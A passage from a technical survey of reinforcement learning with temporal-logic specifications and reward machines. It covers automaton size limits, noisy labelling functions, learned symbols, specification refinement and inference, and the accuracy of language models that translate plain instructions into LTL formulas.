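| one of 4 sequences of 3 places | letters | 753 | 42% | timed out | 99% |
| a goal, with 8 rules for reacting to events | letters | 300 | 74% | timed out | 100% |
| one of 8 sequences of 4 places | zones | 1,162 | 39% | timed out | 79% |

In the zone environment, DeepLTL did slightly better on the finite tasks where it could complete its search. The number of paths limited it more than the number of states did. DeepLTL handled sequence tasks with 83 states but timed out on a set of reaction tasks that averaged 28 states.

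The automata with 1,162 states are the largest in any of these experiments, but the tasks are short. The robot has to complete one of eight sequences, each with four places. Each automaton is large because it tracks progress on all eight sequences at once. SemLTL computed fewer than seven of its states per run on average. DIRL's longest task had twice as many stages, but its graph had only 16 edges.

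For endless tasks, the largest automata had about 70 states. The tests counted visits to accepting states within a limited time instead of estimating the probability of satisfying the specification.

SemLTL and DeepLTL also give up the guarantee that maximising the reward satisfies the specification as well as possible. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they prefer a fast policy even if it is slightly less reliable. Abate and colleagues do the same and add a penalty of 1 for making success impossible. They used a discount factor of 0.94 on the letter grid. With these settings, the 10-step route described earlier, which succeeds with probability 0.8, is worth 0.34, while the 20-step route that always succeeds is worth 0.31.

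### Learning the memory instead of compiling it

Actor-Predictor gives the learner a neural network, called the predictor, instead of an automaton. The predictor reads the entire history of the run and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions based on the current state and the predictor's internal features, which take the place of the automaton state.

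Training alternates between the two networks. The actor completes a batch of runs, and a program checks which satisfy the specification. The actor then learns from the rewards, and the predictor uses the same runs to learn which histories led to success. The learner no longer takes the automaton as input, but someone still has to supply the checking program, which requires an exact specification.

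The theory relies on the strong assumption that, in every environment state, any two automaton states give clearly different probabilities of success under the policy that collected the data. The prediction then identifies the automaton state, and the actor needs no other memory. This assumption fails if the robot in the corridor has to visit both ends in either order. In cell 2, a robot moving at random has the same chance of success whether it has visited only the left end or only the right end. The prediction is therefore the same in both cases, although the robot should go right in the first and left in the second. A good policy makes the problem worse, because with enough time it succeeds with probability 1 in both cases.

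In practice, the features contain more than this one probability. A simple classifier identified the true automaton state from them with over 99 per cent accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot, and 94 per cent on a counting task. On one of the robot tasks, Actor-Predictor earned an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that had access to the automaton, one of them the counterfactual method of Voloshin and colleagues. However, it was the slowest to converge, because it had neither the automaton state nor extra rewards for progress.

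In the counting task, the robot had to complete one errand n times and then a second errand n times on a 10 × 10 grid, for a reward of n. No finite automaton can count without limit, so the baseline used one that stopped at 15. It needed 137 states to record every possible pair of counts, so its size grows only with the square of the limit. Four of the five Actor-Predictor runs reached n = 9 and the other reached 1. The automaton baseline reached 2. Each errand takes 18 steps, so the highest possible n in a 400-step episode is 11.

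This result depended both on the predictor and on giving exponentially more weight to runs with higher rewards. When this weighting was reduced, Actor-Predictor reached only n = 1, the same as ordinary learners without a predictor. The type of network mattered too, since two other common designs for the predictor earned average rewards of about 0.2. The largest automaton that Actor-Predictor has replaced is the one with 137 states, which is easy to build. Nobody has yet tested Actor-Predictor on a specification whose automaton is too large to construct.

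## What happens when the specification or its symbols are wrong?

All the guarantees so far assume that the formula expresses what its author wants and that the labelling function is correct. The satisfaction probability is the probability that the labels satisfy the formula, so if either is wrong, a policy can score 1 and still do the wrong thing.

### One false label

Suppose the robot in the running example recognises q with a camera that falsely reports q in 1 per cent of steps, independently. Over 50 steps away from q, the probability of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39. A false report moves the automaton to "waiting for p", and it has no transition back. The robot goes to p and collects the reward without visiting q, and a check that uses the same camera counts the run as a success.

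If the camera misses q in 10 per cent of steps, the robot only has to stay at q slightly longer. But if the camera falsely reports O in 1 per cent of steps, the automaton enters "failed" in 39 per cent of safe 50-step runs.

Training can make false reports more harmful because it rewards the learner for exploiting them. For example, if the discount factor is 0.99 and a robot starts next to p but more than 50 steps from q, it earns more by standing still until a false report arrives than by heading for q.

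A simple remedy is to replace q with "q and X q", which requires two reports in a row. The probability of a false visit within 50 steps then falls to about 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent. But if the camera mistakes a poster for q, it will probably do so on every step while the poster is in view.

### Acting on uncertain labels

Repeated errors of this kind are the main subject of a study by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*. In one of their tasks, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from worthless iron pyrite. They compared three ways of tracking the machine state:

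- The first treats the most likely label as true. The robot digs at a nearby cell that it rates as 60 per cent likely to hold gold, finds pyrite, and heads for the depot anyway.
- The second keeps a probability for each machine state but treats every label as independent evidence. At a cell with a 30 per cent chance of gold, k digs give an estimated probability of 1 − 0.7ᵏ of having found some, which is 0.97 after ten digs. The true probability is still 0.3, because either every dig there yields gold or none does. The robot therefore keeps digging in the same place.
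- The third trains a model to predict the machine state from the whole history. With this method the robot digs in several different cells.

In a driving task, agents using the first method often reversed through a red light that was out of view of their forward-facing camera. The third method did nearly as well as an agent with true labels in all four environments. But it needs a new model for each reward machine, and the models trained on 2,000 episodes with true labels in three of the environments. All the agents received the true reward during training, so the method still needs a correct labelling function at that stage.

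Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as the labelling function. They measure how often it is wrong about each proposition and update the probability of each machine state accordingly. The new probability of state u′ is proportional to

Σ b(u) P(L | u) P(L̃ | L)

where b(u) is the old probability of u, L̃ is the reported label, and the sum runs over all states u and true labels L for which L takes the machine from u to u′. P(L | u) is the probability that L is true when the machine is in u, and P(L̃ | L) comes from the measured error rates.

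Suppose the camera recognises q 95 per cent of the time and falsely reports it 1 per cent of the time, and the robot is at q in one step out of 1,000. After one report of q, the probability of "waiting for p" is only about 0.09. But the update treats errors at different steps as independent, so if the camera mistakes a poster for q ten times in a row, the probability rises to about 0.6.

On two grid tasks in which 2 per cent of labels were flipped at random, agents that trusted every label succeeded in 55 and 70 per cent of episodes, compared with 79 and 85 per cent for agents using this update. When a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and a window, the update raised success from 59 to 98 per cent, the same as with true labels. It was less effective when the arm had to close and lock them, where success was 53 per cent, compared with 97 per cent with true labels. The vision-language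 model was particularly poor at recognising a closed drawer or window. Estimating the model's error rates requires some runs with true labels.

The reward machine can also be learned from noisy labels. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) learns one using inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. The resulting agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines.

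### Learning what the symbols mean

Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, start with neither a labelling function nor an automaton. A neural network gives the probability pⱼ that the current observation counts as symbol j. Each symbol has a table Tⱼ of transition probabilities between machine states. If the row vector b holds the probabilities of the machine states, each step computes

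b ← Σⱼ pⱼ b Tⱼ

and predicts the reward from the new b. Training adjusts the network and the tables together until the predicted rewards match the observed ones.

In navigation tasks with coordinates or images as observations, agents with these machines generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks. The advantage was largest on tasks with items to avoid, where agents could learn from an immediate penalty for each violation. The model required the correct number of symbols, five, as an input.

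The method also needs an environment that already gives the right rewards, so someone must have solved the labelling problem in another way. The learned symbols have no names, and training does not require them to distinguish situations that always earn the same rewards. If a poster hangs beside q throughout training, the symbol for q may actually represent the poster.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the propositions' names and learns their meanings from labelled examples. In a simulated robotics task with two drawers and three boxes, the training data were 350 runs in which a person operated the robot. One network learned to recognise propositions such as "the red box is lifted". Other networks learned how close the robot was to making each proposition true or false, which replaced hand-made distance functions. The agent could then train on any reward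 machine written with these propositions, using rewards it calculated itself.

The agent learned to pick up all three boxes in order in every training run, even though no recorded run involved more than one box. It was less reliable at finding a green box that might be in a closed drawer, with an average score of 0.61 out of 1. A model trained on the same data to predict the reward for whole tasks did much worse. Agents trained with it scored highly by its predictions but earned nothing under the true labels.

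The researchers could make that comparison only because they had a correct labelling function for the simulator. Without one, nobody would have known that the high scores were meaningless. Li, Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is still vulnerable to ambiguity in the propositions.

### Formulas that are too coarse to learn from

Even when the formula and labels are correct, they may give the learner too little guidance. Suppose the region q includes a ledge from which the robot can't get to p. Any arrival in q counts as a visit, so the robot may keep landing on the ledge. AutoSpec, the system of Ambadkar and colleagues, rewrites specifications to deal with such cases. It works on the graph of subtasks that DIRL trains. If the policy for a subtask succeeds less often than a chosen threshold, AutoSpec tries four changes in order and keeps the first one that gets the policy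 above the threshold:

1. SeqRefine shrinks the target region to the part that successful runs reached, and adds areas where runs went wrong to the region to avoid.
2. AddRefine inserts a waypoint near the midpoints of successful runs.
3. PastRefine divides the starting region with a straight boundary and keeps the side from which runs succeeded.
4. OrRefine adds a route through another region already in the graph.

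In the example, PastRefine could cut the ledge out of q.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The reverse does not hold, so a refinement based on a few unrepresentative runs could rule out the best policy. They also argue that no procedure can be guaranteed to find a suitable refinement whenever one exists, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a policy in a continuous environment satisfies even a simple specification.

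In tests of the individual steps, excluding a blocked room from the goal region raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent, and adding a waypoint raised it from 20 to 90 per cent. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, DIRL succeeded about 20 per cent of the time alone and about 60 per cent with AutoSpec, which increased training time from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec could not help a second learner, LSTS, which spread its training over all the subtasks at once and left some without any successful runs for AutoSpec to use.

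AutoSpec responds only when a policy fails to satisfy the formula. If the specification's author wrote p but meant a different place, AutoSpec would help the robot reach p more reliably.

### Inferring the task from behaviour

When nobody has written a specification, it may be possible to infer one from an expert's behaviour. In the corridor, an expert moves left from cell 2 at the start but right from cell 2 after visiting cell 0, so the two histories must lead to different memory states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, collect such pairs of histories and, without being given labels or rewards, use a logic solver to find every labelling and transition table consistent with them.

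They prove that histories longer than |S|u² steps add no constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of machine states allowed. For a patrol of four rooms on a 4 × 4 grid, with four machine states, this is 256 steps. Histories of nine steps were enough to recover the correct machine and groups of cells, apart from their names, but this required 414 million pairs. A second version, which chooses pairs that would eliminate about half of the remaining candidates, needed only 292,000 pairs and about half the computing time. It found the correct answer in 29 of 30 trials.

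The method assumes that the expert's exact action probabilities are known after every history, so it is still far from learning from a few demonstrations. It also can't recover a requirement that never affects the expert's behaviour. If q is in cell 3 of the corridor, every route to p passes through it, so the expert acts the same way whether or not the task mentions q. The inferred machine could leave q out, and a robot that used it in another building would then go straight to p.

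### Asking about examples

Most users lack the expertise to write temporal formulas, as Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. But people can often judge an example. Roy and Huang (2026) build a formula from such judgements in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Their learner lists every LTLf formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the answers so far. It picks two that differ, finds a sequence of events that satisfies only one of them, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable, so each answer eliminates at least one candidate.

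This would settle an ambiguity in the running example. The LTL formula allows the robot to enter O after reaching p, while the SPECTRL version forbids it until the run ends. The sequence {q}, {p}, {O} satisfies only the LTL formula, so asking the user whether that sequence is acceptable shows which version they want.

If the right formula is on the list and the learner compares all the candidates, it will find a formula equivalent to the right one. The user can also check the result on 30 random sequences. If the formula agrees with the user on all 30, then with 95 per cent confidence it disagrees on at most 10 per cent of sequences from the same distribution.

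Roy and Huang tested 36 formulas with up to seven symbols, the size of the running example. After ten initial examples, the learner needed another 6.2 answers on average when any sequence was possible, and 2.5 when the environment limited what could happen. Correct hints about the kind of requirement reduced the number of questions by up to 16 per cent. The learner was told the formula's size to within one symbol, and the teacher was a program that never made mistakes. A human teacher might make them, and a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right formula.

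### Translating plain instructions

Language models can write a formula directly from an instruction. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, and Schön and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula:

| Test | Source | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| randomly generated formulas | Bayat and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% |
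| instructions for a robot among coloured regions | Bayat and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.4% |
| robot errands with numbered places and objects | Schön and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% |
| formulas with five colours | Schön and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| commands for a mine rover | Schön and colleagues, November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.2% |

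GPT-6 Astra scored 0.7 to 2.5 points lower on the last three tests. Even in the best result, about 17 of the 599 rover commands received a wrong formula.

In the tests by Bayat and colleagues, accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the instruction mattered less. Many of the random formulas are more complicated than anything a robot's user would ask for. Some errors also came from the English instructions. Reviewers rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrased instructions, which raised the average score by about 9 points.

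Models also have to connect the words of an instruction to the available propositions. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) found that accuracy dropped severely when systems had to do this instead of using placeholders.

Valid syntax is little evidence of a correct translation. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7 per cent of the system's formulas were syntactically correct, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. Schön and colleagues' translator always produces a well-formed formula because it chooses from fixed options, but it still mistranslated 20 per cent of the errands and 4.6 per cent of the rover commands.

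Some systems produce a reward machine instead of a formula. *ARM-FM* (2025) generates one from a task description. In a test of RM-VLM's translation step, the language model attempted 12 tasks ten times each and wrote a correct machine in 114 of the 120 attempts. The other six machines were malformed, which software can detect. When the model received the propositions in advance, all 120 were correct.

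No translator can resolve an ambiguity that the instruction leaves open. "Go to q, then p, and avoid O" does not specify whether the robot may enter O afterwards. Bayat and colleagues therefore translate the formula back into English by fixed rules and ask the user to confirm it before computing a controller. They have not yet measured how many errors users catch this way.

### Failing the formula and missing the intent

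A policy that violates its formula needs more training, or perhaps an easier specification, but if it satisfies a formula its author did not mean, the formula needs to change, because more training only makes the policy better at the wrong task. Among the instructions that Bayat and colleagues translated correctly, every controller they computed satisfied its formula, and the same software would produce controllers that satisfy an incorrect formula just as reliably.

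Detecting the second problem requires information from outside the formula:

| Method | Detects a policy that fails the formula | Detects a mismatch with the intent |
|---|---|---|
| running the automaton on test runs | yes, if the labels are right | no |
| AutoSpec | yes, and identifies the subtask | no |
| tracking uncertain labels | no | no, but reduces the effect of known label errors |
| learning symbols from labelled runs | only according to the learned labels | wrong labels only, by testing on new labelled runs |
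| inferring a machine from an expert | no | yes, if someone compares it with the written formula and the expert's behaviour shows the difference |
| asking about examples | no | yes, if the propositions can express the difference |
| translating the formula back into English | no | yes, if the user notices |

The choice of propositions limits even the methods that ask a person for feedback. Roy and Huang's learner shows the user a sequence of labels rather than the robot's behaviour. The earlier policy that pressed far too hard while scratching a patient's itch would appear only as "at the arm, scratching", so the user would accept it and might object only after seeing the robot act.
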